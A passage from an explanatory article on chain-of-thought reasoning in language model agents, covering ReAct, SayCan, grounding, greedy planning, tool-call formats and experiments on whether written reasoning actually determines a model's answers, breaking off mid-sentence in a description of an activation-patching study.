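# Chain-of-thought reasoning in language model agents, and how early errors spread through it

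## Language models, written reasoning and agents

Chain-of-thought reasoning is text in which a language model sets out intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do systems that browse websites or handle customers' refunds. The model usually writes some reasoning before it acts, and each new step builds on the text of earlier ones, so the longer an agent runs, the more of its text depends on its own earlier text. An early mistake can therefore make later steps wrong too. Researchers call this error propagation.

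### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Software converts the input into a sequence of tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model runs again on the sequence, now one token longer, and so on until the output is complete. For an input x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

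p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor in the formula is the probability of the next token given the context, which is the input and all the output so far. The formula does not distinguish words the user supplied from words the model produced, or true statements from false ones.

The context has a maximum size, called the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's description of the company's coding agent, defines it as the largest number of tokens that one call to the model can use, including both input and output.

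Generating text only adds to a model's context. A model can write that an earlier figure was wrong and give a better one, but the wrong figure stays in the context unless outside software removes it. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse computation from the earlier call. Once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex compacts it by replacing the list of messages with a shorter list that represents them. An early error remains after compaction if the shorter list repeats it.

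### Writing out the steps

A model that answers immediately must do the whole calculation while generating only a token or two. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability*, a guide for developers, gives an example from an older model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When asked how many blue golf balls there were, the model answered 8, the total number of golf balls. It solved the problem reliably when prompted to think step by step.

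A slightly longer problem shows what the written steps do. A school shop has 3 boxes of 24 pens. It sells 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many pens does each class get? A correct chain runs:

> The shop has 3 boxes of 24 pens, so it has 3 × 24 = 72 pens. It sells 15, which leaves 72 − 15 = 57. It shares these among 3 classes, so each class gets 57 ÷ 3 = 19 pens.

The numbers 3, 24, 15 and 3 come from the question, and the model wrote 72 and 57 itself. When the model subtracts, it can read 72 from its context instead of multiplying again. The division uses neither 24 nor 15, so the last line depends on the boxes and the sale only through the 57.

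Researchers first got models to work like this by training them on examples. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the final answer. For 29 + 57, the training text showed that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries 0, and then the answer, 86. Large models could also learn the format from a few examples in the prompt. After a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) saw four worked problems, its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

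Nye and colleagues hoped that scratchpads would also limit the build-up of small errors. Inside a network, a quantity is a pattern of continuous values that can drift a little at every stage. A written digit is discrete, so it cannot drift in this way, but the model can still write the wrong digit, and the next line will use it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also notes that scratchpads keep intermediate results available for reuse but do not check that each result follows from the one before.

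Chain-of-thought prompting removed the need to train a model to write out its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before the question, each with a problem, a chain of reasoning in ordinary language and an answer. The model then continued in the same style. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method did not help small models, and below about 10 billion parameters it usually lowered accuracy, because the models wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

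Wei and colleagues also had a smaller Google model, LaMDA, give its answer before its reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K was then 6.1%, about the same as with no reasoning (6.5%), compared with 14.3% when the reasoning came first. This is as expected, since the model generates text token by token and later text cannot influence earlier tokens. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of them, a minor fault, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step, was enough to spoil reasoning that was otherwise almost correct. The others contained misreadings of the problem or lost coherence.

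*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can elicit written reasoning without worked examples. The method calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to complete a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", given the question and that reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% for the same model with eight worked examples. It brought no gain on commonsense questions. The two calls make it easy to see that the answer depends on the earlier reasoning, because the software gives the model its own text as input whether or not that text is correct.

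### From prompting to reasoning models

These figures are now out of date, because developers have since trained models to write a long reasoning trace before answering, without being asked. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the first of these reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, to 2024. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge the outputs by checking the answer or running the code.

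Such a trace can include answers that the model considers and then rejects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, prints two responses to a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground. Without reasoning, the model answered that it was a sugar cube. The reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its trace, compared them with the lines of the riddle and chose the coffee bean. The two wrong candidates stayed in the context but did not lead to a wrong answer, because the model rejected them later in the trace.

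Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal benefits and took 20–80% more time. Non-reasoning models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

The newer traces are harder for outsiders to study because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text, according to Quanta Magazine. In the Codex system that Bolin describes, the user's machine receives a readable summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version of the original. It sends both back with the next request, and the server decrypts the original. Reasoning that the user cannot read can therefore stay in the model's context and affect what it does next.

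### The name "inner monologue"

The practice is older than the research papers on it. *NN Inner Monologue*, an undated page by the writer Gwern, traces it to July 2020, when early users of GPT-3 and of the text game AI Dungeon 2 noticed that the model failed at simple multiplication but could get the answer if the user set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The journalist Alex Reisner, in an April 2026 article for *The Atlantic*, also credits the trick to gamers in 2020, on the forum 4chan. Gwern calls step-by-step prompting methods "inner monologue" and regards scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting as rediscoveries.

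The term "inner monologue" also has a narrower meaning in robotics. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a system that keeps adding text reports about a robot's surroundings to the prompt of the model that plans the robot's actions. The idea was inspired by how people talk to themselves while unlocking a door, noting that one key doesn't fit, trying another, and noting that it worked.

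In both uses the name describes text and does not imply that a model experiences anything while producing it. Some researchers would rather drop such language. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group presented a position paper in 2026 titled "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" Quanta Magazine links their complaint to a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what still needs proof. The terms "thought" and "reasoning" are too well established to avoid, but McDermott's warning applies to both.

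### The agent loop

Huang's robot already has the structure of an agent: text goes in, an action comes out, and a report of the result joins the text. In *ReAct*, another paper of 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave this cycle the form in which many later writers describe it, with a written thought, an action and an observation. One round of the three is a step. Stripped to its essentials, the program looks like this:

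```
context    = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
trajectory = copy of context

repeat:
    thought, action = model(context)      # written token by token
    add thought and action to context and trajectory

    if action is a final message to the user:
        stop

    observation = run(action)
    add observation to context and trajectory

    if context is close to its size limit:
        context = compact(context)        # the only line that removes text
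```

In an example from Bolin's account of Codex, a user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model writes some reasoning about the request and then a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The software runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt. The model then chooses its next step with the request, its earlier reasoning and the file all in its context. This loop may run through hundreds of tool calls before the model ends it by writing a message to the user.

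Everything in the pseudocode except the call to the model is ordinary software, which engineers call the harness or sometimes the scaffold. It builds the context, runs the tools and determines when to stop, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together. In a separate post on long-running applications, Anthropic engineers describe a harness that splits a coding job over several sessions. One agent turns the specification into a list of tasks. A second builds the features one at a time and leaves structured notes for the next session. Information about earlier work reaches a new session mainly through those notes, including any errors in them.

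The trajectory, also called a transcript, is the full record of a run. After compaction, the trajectory still holds the early steps, while the model's context may hold only a summary of them. Researchers therefore read trajectories to find where a run went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute has analysed almost 6,400 of them from its own tests, because an average pass rate measures how often agents fail but gives little information about how they fail.

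Even a complete trajectory does not establish whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the outside world after the run. A booking agent may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

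## How written reasoning turns a goal into an action

A harness can run an action only if the model writes it in a form the harness recognises, such as a command or a tool's name with its arguments. A thought can take any form because no software runs it. ReAct treats thoughts and actions as the same kind of output, and at each point the model writes either an action for the outside world or a thought for its own context.

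### Thoughts change only the context

Yao and colleagues start from an agent that writes no reasoning. At time t it receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions, such as searching or clicking a button. Its context is the history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The language model is the agent's policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action aₜ in context cₜ. An agent that acts immediately, like a model that answers immediately, has no written reasoning to draw on. In one household text game, an agent that wrote no reasoning failed to register that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept acting as if the shaker were there.

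ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. The agent can now choose an ordinary action from A or a thought from L. A thought does nothing to the environment and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

The model then draws its next output from π(· | cₜ₊₁) instead of π(· | cₜ). A thought can therefore affect the world only by changing the probabilities of later actions, and measuring the size of that change takes experiments.

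Because there is no limit to the thoughts a model could write, learning from scratch which ones are useful would be very hard. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using PaLM, which could already write fluent text, and showing it between one and six worked examples. People made these examples by solving a task and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. For factual questions, the examples had a thought before every action. For games and shopping, where a task can take dozens of actions, the timing of thoughts was left to the model.

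The thoughts in these examples did several jobs:

- They split the goal into parts ("I need to search x, find y, then find z").
- They extracted a fact from a long observation, such as the year a magazine started.
- They added everyday knowledge, for example that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.
- They tracked which parts of the task were finished and what came next.
- They handled exceptions, for example by rewording a search that had found nothing.
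- They combined the facts into a final answer.

### An example: sending an invoice

Suppose a small firm's assistant receives the instruction "Send Maria the latest invoice over £500." It has three tools, which search the address book, search the invoices and send an email. An invented run could look like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need Maria's contact details and the invoice. Then I can send it. | `find_contacts(name="Maria")` | C-14: Maria Lopez, Harbour Café, customer. C-31: Maria Chen, bookkeeper. |
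| 2 | Invoices go to customers, so this is Maria Lopez. I'll look for the café's invoices over £500. | `find_invoices(customer="Harbour Café", min_net=500)` | No. 203: £550, issued 14 May, due 30 June. No. 207: £600, issued 28 May, due 11 June. |
| 3 | The latest is no. 207, issued on 28 May. I'll send it. | `send_email(to="C-14", attach="207.pdf")` | Sent. |
| 4 | The invoice has gone, so the task is finished. | Final message: "I've sent Maria the latest invoice over £500." | None |

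In the first thought, the model only splits up the goal. In the second, it decides which Maria the user meant. Its reason is plausible, but bookkeepers also need copies of invoices. The decision limits the next search to one customer's invoices. If the model had chosen Maria Chen, it would probably have searched every customer's invoices and might have found a different one.

Step 2 contains another decision that appears only in the action, where the argument `min_net` applies the £500 limit to the price before tax. Suppose the firm also issued invoice 211 to the café on 2 June, for £430 before tax and £516 with tax. The search leaves it out, so nothing in the model's context shows that it exists. Even careful reasoning in the third thought could not correct the omission without another search.

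In step 3 the model takes "latest" to mean the latest issue date, which gives invoice 207. The latest due date would give 203, and counting tax towards the £500 would give 211. Under any of these readings, the model would send a real invoice to a real contact and get back the same message, "Sent". Its final message repeats the user's words, so it doesn't show which Maria received which invoice.

Each of these choices became a premise for the steps after it. In its third thought, the agent compared two invoices because it had already decided, in the second step, whose invoices to search and how to count the £500.

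*ReSpAct* (Dongre, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended ReAct by letting the agent speak to the user, whose reply enters the context as an observation. In one example, a user wants to visit something in the centre of Cambridge and also needs a four-star guesthouse with free parking. The ReAct agent assumed that the guesthouse had to be central too, found none and eventually booked a hotel. The ReSpAct agent asked, learned that any area would do and booked a guesthouse.

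Letting the agent speak to the user raised its success rate by 6 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 4 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some of the gain may come from extra help rather than from clearing up ambiguity, because in some ALFWorld runs the user told the agent where to find the object.

### Grounding: from words to possible actions

In the invoice example, the software can run every action the model writes. Early language models often described sensible plans in words that no robot or program could carry out. Turning a described intention into an action that the environment can carry out is called grounding.

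#### Matching text to a list of permitted actions

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to plan everyday tasks, then tested the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household with a fixed set of actions. Human judges thought 78% of GPT-3's plans would complete the task, compared with 70% of plans that people had written with a more restrictive tool. But the simulator could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. Some steps had the wrong format, and others used words that the simulator did not recognise or ambiguous ones such as "open TV" for "switch on TV".

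Their solution worked one step at a time:

1. The software found the solved example most similar to the new task and put it in the prompt.
2. The language model wrote several candidates for the next step in ordinary words.
3. A second model converted each candidate, and each of the 47,522 permitted steps, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software then measured how similar they were.
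4. The software chose the permitted step with the best score and added it to the prompt in place of the model's own wording. The language model continued from there.

The score combined similarity of meaning with the probability that the language model had given to its candidate:

score = similarity(candidate, permitted step) + β × log-probability(candidate)

The log-probability is an average over the candidate's tokens, and β sets how much it counts.

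The simulator could run 18% of the plans from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. That share rose to 79% when the software translated each step into a permitted one before the model wrote the next. It rose only to 55% when the software translated the plan after the model had finished, so letting each new step build on a permitted one helped.

However, the share of Codex's plans that people judged correct fell from 65% to 55%. The matching did poorly on compound instructions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and it sometimes ended a plan early because no permitted step was close enough. Grounding can therefore introduce an error that the model did not make, and the model then continues from the altered text.

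#### Weighting suggestions by what the robot can do

A permitted action may still be impossible at a given moment. A robot that knows how to pick up a sponge cannot do so if there is no sponge in reach. SayCan, a Google system described by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, combined a language model's suggestions with estimates of what a kitchen robot could do. For each skill it multiplied two probabilities:

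p(skill advances the task) ∝ p(skill succeeds | current state) × p(skill's description | instruction)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor comes from a network, separate from the language model, that was trained by reinforcement learning to predict from the camera image whether the skill will work. The second factor is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The software uses these probabilities rather than having the model write a plan freely.

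Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks a robot for help. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). With no sponge in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers for each skill gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The software then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" has the highest score.

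Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and successfully completed 74%. Without the estimates of success, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen. The language model caused 65% of the errors, and the estimates of success caused the rest. On the longest tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, such as after bringing one of two objects.

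SayCan originally did this without written reasoning, and it had trouble with requests containing "not" or "without". Ahn and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the model first wrote an explanation. When a user asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda. The software then scored the skills with that sentence in the prompt, and the robot's plan began with finding a lime soda. As in the invoice example, one written sentence replaced the user's description with a specific object. Ahn and colleagues show a few successes of this kind but give no success rate.

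#### Reporting results as text

SayCan's language model got no feedback on whether a skill had worked. The software added the skill's description to the plan either way, so a failed attempt to pick up a can looked the same in the prompt as a successful one. After each skill, the Inner Monologue system of Huang and colleagues gave the language model a success detector's report on whether the skill had worked and a scene description listing the objects present.

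In 120 trials in a real kitchen, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding reports of success or failure raised the rate to 48.7%, and adding object descriptions as well raised it to 60.4%. The gains were largest when the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed 0% to 12.5% of tasks, depending on the type, while the system with both kinds of feedback completed 33% to 75%. People supplied the object descriptions in the kitchen, so these results show how much accurate feedback helps, but not how well a robot could produce it alone.

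The reports could also be wrong. If the detector missed a success, the robot repeated a finished action, and if it reported a success that had not happened, the model continued as if the action had been completed. Sometimes the model proposed skills involving objects that were not in the scene, despite correct reports.

### What ReAct achieved and where it failed

ReAct combined this kind of feedback with freely written thoughts. Yao and colleagues compared it with writing actions without thoughts and with chain-of-thought prompting without actions. The table shows the share of tasks that PaLM got right. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER tasks require judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

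| Benchmark | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | 45% | not tested | 71% |
| WebShop | 30.1% | not tested | 40.0% |

Thoughts helped most where the agent had many actions to take. In ALFWorld, agents that wrote no thoughts failed to divide up the goal or lost track of the state of the house. When Yao and colleagues restricted thoughts to stating the goal and the current subgoal, to imitate Inner Monologue, the best result fell from 71% to 53%. The restricted agent often misjudged when a subgoal was finished or did not work out where an object was likely to be.

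On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. The researchers read 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone. In one frequent pattern, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, a search returned nothing useful and the model had difficulty recovering. Most of the remaining failures, for both methods, were correct answers that did not match the expected wording.

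Looking things up removed one source of error and added another. Yao and colleagues got their best HotpotQA result, 35.1%, by combining ReAct with chain-of-thought reasoning. When ReAct did not answer within seven steps, the software discarded the attempt and used the most common answer from 21 separate chains of thought.

These figures come from a 2022 model whose search tool returned only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. Current agents may still get stuck in loops or run unhelpful searches, but the percentages do not describe them.

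Yao and colleagues also edited two thoughts by hand in a failed ALFWorld run, deleting a false sentence from one and adding hints to the other, and the agent then completed the task. This shows that the text of a thought can change what an agent does, although it is a single case and the hints gave the agent new information.

### Planning once or reasoning between actions

An agent can write its whole plan at the start or decide on each action as it goes. A plan written at the start cannot use anything the agent learns later. In the invoice example, such a plan would not cover the choice between two Marias, because the model would have written it before searching the address book.

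Huang and colleagues measured the effect of checking during a task, using a real robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted objects on a table. When the system identified the objects only once, before it began, it completed 20% of tasks. When it updated the list and checked for success after every action, it completed 90%. The first look had missed objects hidden behind others, and without later checks the robot did not retry failed moves. The experiment included only ten runs of each task.

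Reasoning between actions has a different weakness. The model may choose what looks best now and overlook what it will lead to. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning is inherently "greedy" in this sense. They model it as a policy that gives each available action a score based on the current state, and always takes the highest:

π(s) = the action a with the highest score û(s, a)

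Here s is the current state, and nothing requires the score û to reflect what happens later.

They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose it scores action a above action b, and neither action brings an immediate reward, but a leads to a dead end and b leads to a reward of M on the next move. The greedy agent takes a and gets nothing, however large M is.

Considering more options at once does not solve the problem. Beam search keeps the B best partial plans at each stage, for example the best eight. If B + 1 dead ends all score higher than b, the search drops b at the first stage. An agent that looked one move further ahead would see the reward and choose b.

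The proof covers the worst case and does not establish how often real tasks contain such traps. Wang and colleagues also show that looking ahead has the same limit, since an agent that looks k moves ahead can fail if the reward comes after move k.

To see whether greedy agents fall into traps in practice, the researchers used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts, from one person, place or thing to the next. Every network contained at least one path to the answer. The researchers identified traps by calculating where each possible first move led. A move counted as a trap if it had one of the highest immediate scores but made the answer unreachable or much further away than another move would. They compared four ways of choosing a move:

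| Method | Took a trap at the first move | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Looking two moves ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Before each move, FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 possible futures by default, each up to three moves deep. A language model compares these futures and scores each one as a whole. The software passes the scores back to the first moves that led to them, takes the best first move, and starts again from the new position.

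The first move mattered a great deal. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when the forced first move was a trap.

This is good evidence against choosing actions by their immediate score, but weaker evidence against written reasoning, because the greedy agent in this test was a formula for picking the highest score. A model can use written reasoning to look ahead. Before step 3 of the invoice example, it could write that it cannot take back an email and that asking "Which Maria?" would take only a moment. The proof also assumes a fixed score, while a language model's preference can change when its context describes an action's consequences.

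In Wang and colleagues' tests on 200 ALFWorld tasks, ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, less than one task behind ReAct with FLARE. The researchers say that model has partial lookahead. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which were not trained to write long reasoning traces.

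FLARE also needs a way to simulate the results of an action. That is easy in a network of facts or a text game, but an agent cannot test an email to a customer unless someone has built a safe copy of the email system.

### Tool calls and stored reasoning in 2026

Developers now handle much of the grounding problem by giving the model a formal description of each tool. *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, uses a weather tool as an example. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and one required text argument, the location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a structured request with the tool's name and the location "Paris". The developer's software runs the tool and sends back the temperature, and the model writes its answer.

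In the same format, step 3 of the invoice example would look roughly like this:

```
{ "name": "send_email",
  "input": { "to": "C-14", "attach": "207.pdf" } }
```

With this format, a harness doesn't have to guess which permitted action a piece of free text refers to. It can check that the request names a real tool and includes the required arguments. But a request with C-31 in place of C-14 would pass the same checks, so the model still has to choose the right Maria.

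#### When the model reasons

Claude can reason once, at the start of its turn, or again after each tool result, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, Claude plans both steps at the start, then uses a calculator and queries a database without reasoning again. With interleaving, it reasons about the calculator's result of $7,500 before querying the database, and about the database's average of $5,200 before answering. Both versions correctly report that revenue is 44% above average. The difference would matter if a tool returned something unexpected, such as two contacts with the same name.

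In Anthropic's adaptive mode, the model decides whether and how much to reason, and interleaving is automatic. On simple requests, the model may write no reasoning.

Developers can also force a model to call a tool. On some Claude models, the response then begins with the tool call, so the agent acts without writing any reasoning first. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and several other recent models return an error for such requests when adaptive thinking is on.

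Anthropic once offered a "think" tool, a more literal version of ReAct's idea, which gave the model a dedicated space to reason during a task. Anthropic now recommends its built-in reasoning feature instead in most cases.

#### Whether earlier reasoning stays in the context

In ReAct's formula, every thought stays in the context. In current systems, this depends on the harness. With Claude, as with OpenAI's coding agent, the developer's software receives the model's reasoning and has to send it back. Claude's reasoning comes in pieces called thinking blocks, which must be returned unchanged. If the software omits them, Claude loses that reasoning, possibly without an error message.

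Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company made the rules stricter in 2026. Its servers now check that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and the model then continues without that reasoning. The rule applies to all users of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's programming interface. For four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

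The rule is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but it also affects ordinary harnesses that shorten or rewrite old messages to save space. Anthropic offers these harnesses its own compaction, which can keep the most recent turns word for word.

Removing a thought does not undo the decision made in it. Suppose the invoice agent's reasoning is removed from its context after step 2. The context still contains the search for Harbour Café's invoices and the two results, but not the sentence "Invoices go to customers, so this is Maria Lopez", which was the only sign that the model had made an assumption. The model may then act as if the user had specified Maria.

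#### Training data with a reason before each action

Developers also train models on examples that contain a written reason before each action. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made such examples from 39,000 YouTube tutorials about using computers. Its software detected clicks and typing in the videos and worked out details such as each click's position. This produced 1.52 million steps, each with a screenshot, a short "inner monologue" and an action.

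GPT-5, not the people in the videos, wrote these monologues afterwards. Its prompt included the action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of what the presenter said from a minute before the action to a minute after. From this it wrote a short statement of what the person intended and expected to happen.

Adding the video data to a small model's training raised its success rate on a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. This result compares training with and without the videos, so it does not show how much the monologues contributed. A model trained this way learns to write a reason before acting, although in its training data the action came first and GPT-5 wrote the reason to fit it.

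## Does the written reasoning decide the action?

In step 3 of the invoice example, the agent wrote "The latest is no. 207, issued on 28 May. I'll send it" and then sent invoice 207. The order of the text doesn't prove that the sentence caused the action. There are three possibilities:

- The text carries out the computation. The model finds the latest invoice by writing out the comparison, and could not choose reliably without it.
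- The text influences a decision that the model has partly made. The model already leans towards 207, and the sentence could strengthen or overturn that preference.
- The text rationalises the decision. The model would send 207 whatever it wrote.

A mistake in the thought would reach the customer in the first case, might reach them in the second, and would not in the third.

Researchers usually discuss this question in terms of faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer. Whether the action depends on the trace is a narrower question. A trace can omit an important cause of an action and still affect the action, so even an unfaithful trace can spread errors.

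### Why some problems need written steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. When the model writes an intermediate result and reads it back, it can use all its layers again, starting from that result.

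Suppose someone lines up five different cups and repeatedly swaps any two of them. Each swap acts on the order that the last one left. A model that gives the final order immediately has the same number of layers to work out a thousand swaps as it has for three. If it instead writes down the order after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much an idealised transformer gains from such writing. Here n is the length of the input:

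| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which excludes the five cups |
| About log n | Slightly more, but not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

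A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. In the cups problem, the states are the 120 possible orders. The limits in the first two rows depend on widely believed conjectures that certain classes of problem are different.

Merrill and Sabharwal built on a 2023 result by Feng and colleagues about an arithmetic problem that transformers can solve with a chain of thought but probably not without one. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of this kind typically make the transformer imitate a simple machine and store the machine's state in the written tokens. The transformer then depends entirely on the text, so if it writes one wrong order of the cups, every later order will also be wrong unless a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

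The proofs show what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, but not that a trained model uses its text this way. A model may be able to solve a short problem within its layers, without relying on the text. Models can also get more sequential computation without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) examines models that run through their layers repeatedly, which would leave no written reasoning to read.

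### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting mistakes

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

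First they cut each chain short, after each sentence in turn, and asked the model to answer without further reasoning. If the answer matched the one from the full chain, the missing sentences had made no difference to it.

Another model then rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was listed and slightly closer to 6%.

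The table gives results for four of the tests. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
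| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so it must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no content. This did not raise accuracy on any of the tests, so any gains this model got from reasoning depended on the words themselves.

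Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a weakness in experiments that corrupt part of a chain of thought. Worked solutions in maths benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, and errors in the working above it did little harm.

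Garcia also gave models correct working with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. An agent built on a small model might likewise follow an earlier conclusion such as "this is Maria Lopez" without using the reason given for it.

Another drawback of editing the text is that the model can notice that the edited version conflicts with the question. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their models followed chains of two to six invented facts and wrote down each intermediate result. For each result, the researchers prepared a second run with one fact changed, then copied the activations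 for the written result from that run into the first. They knew what the final answer should become if the model was using that result.

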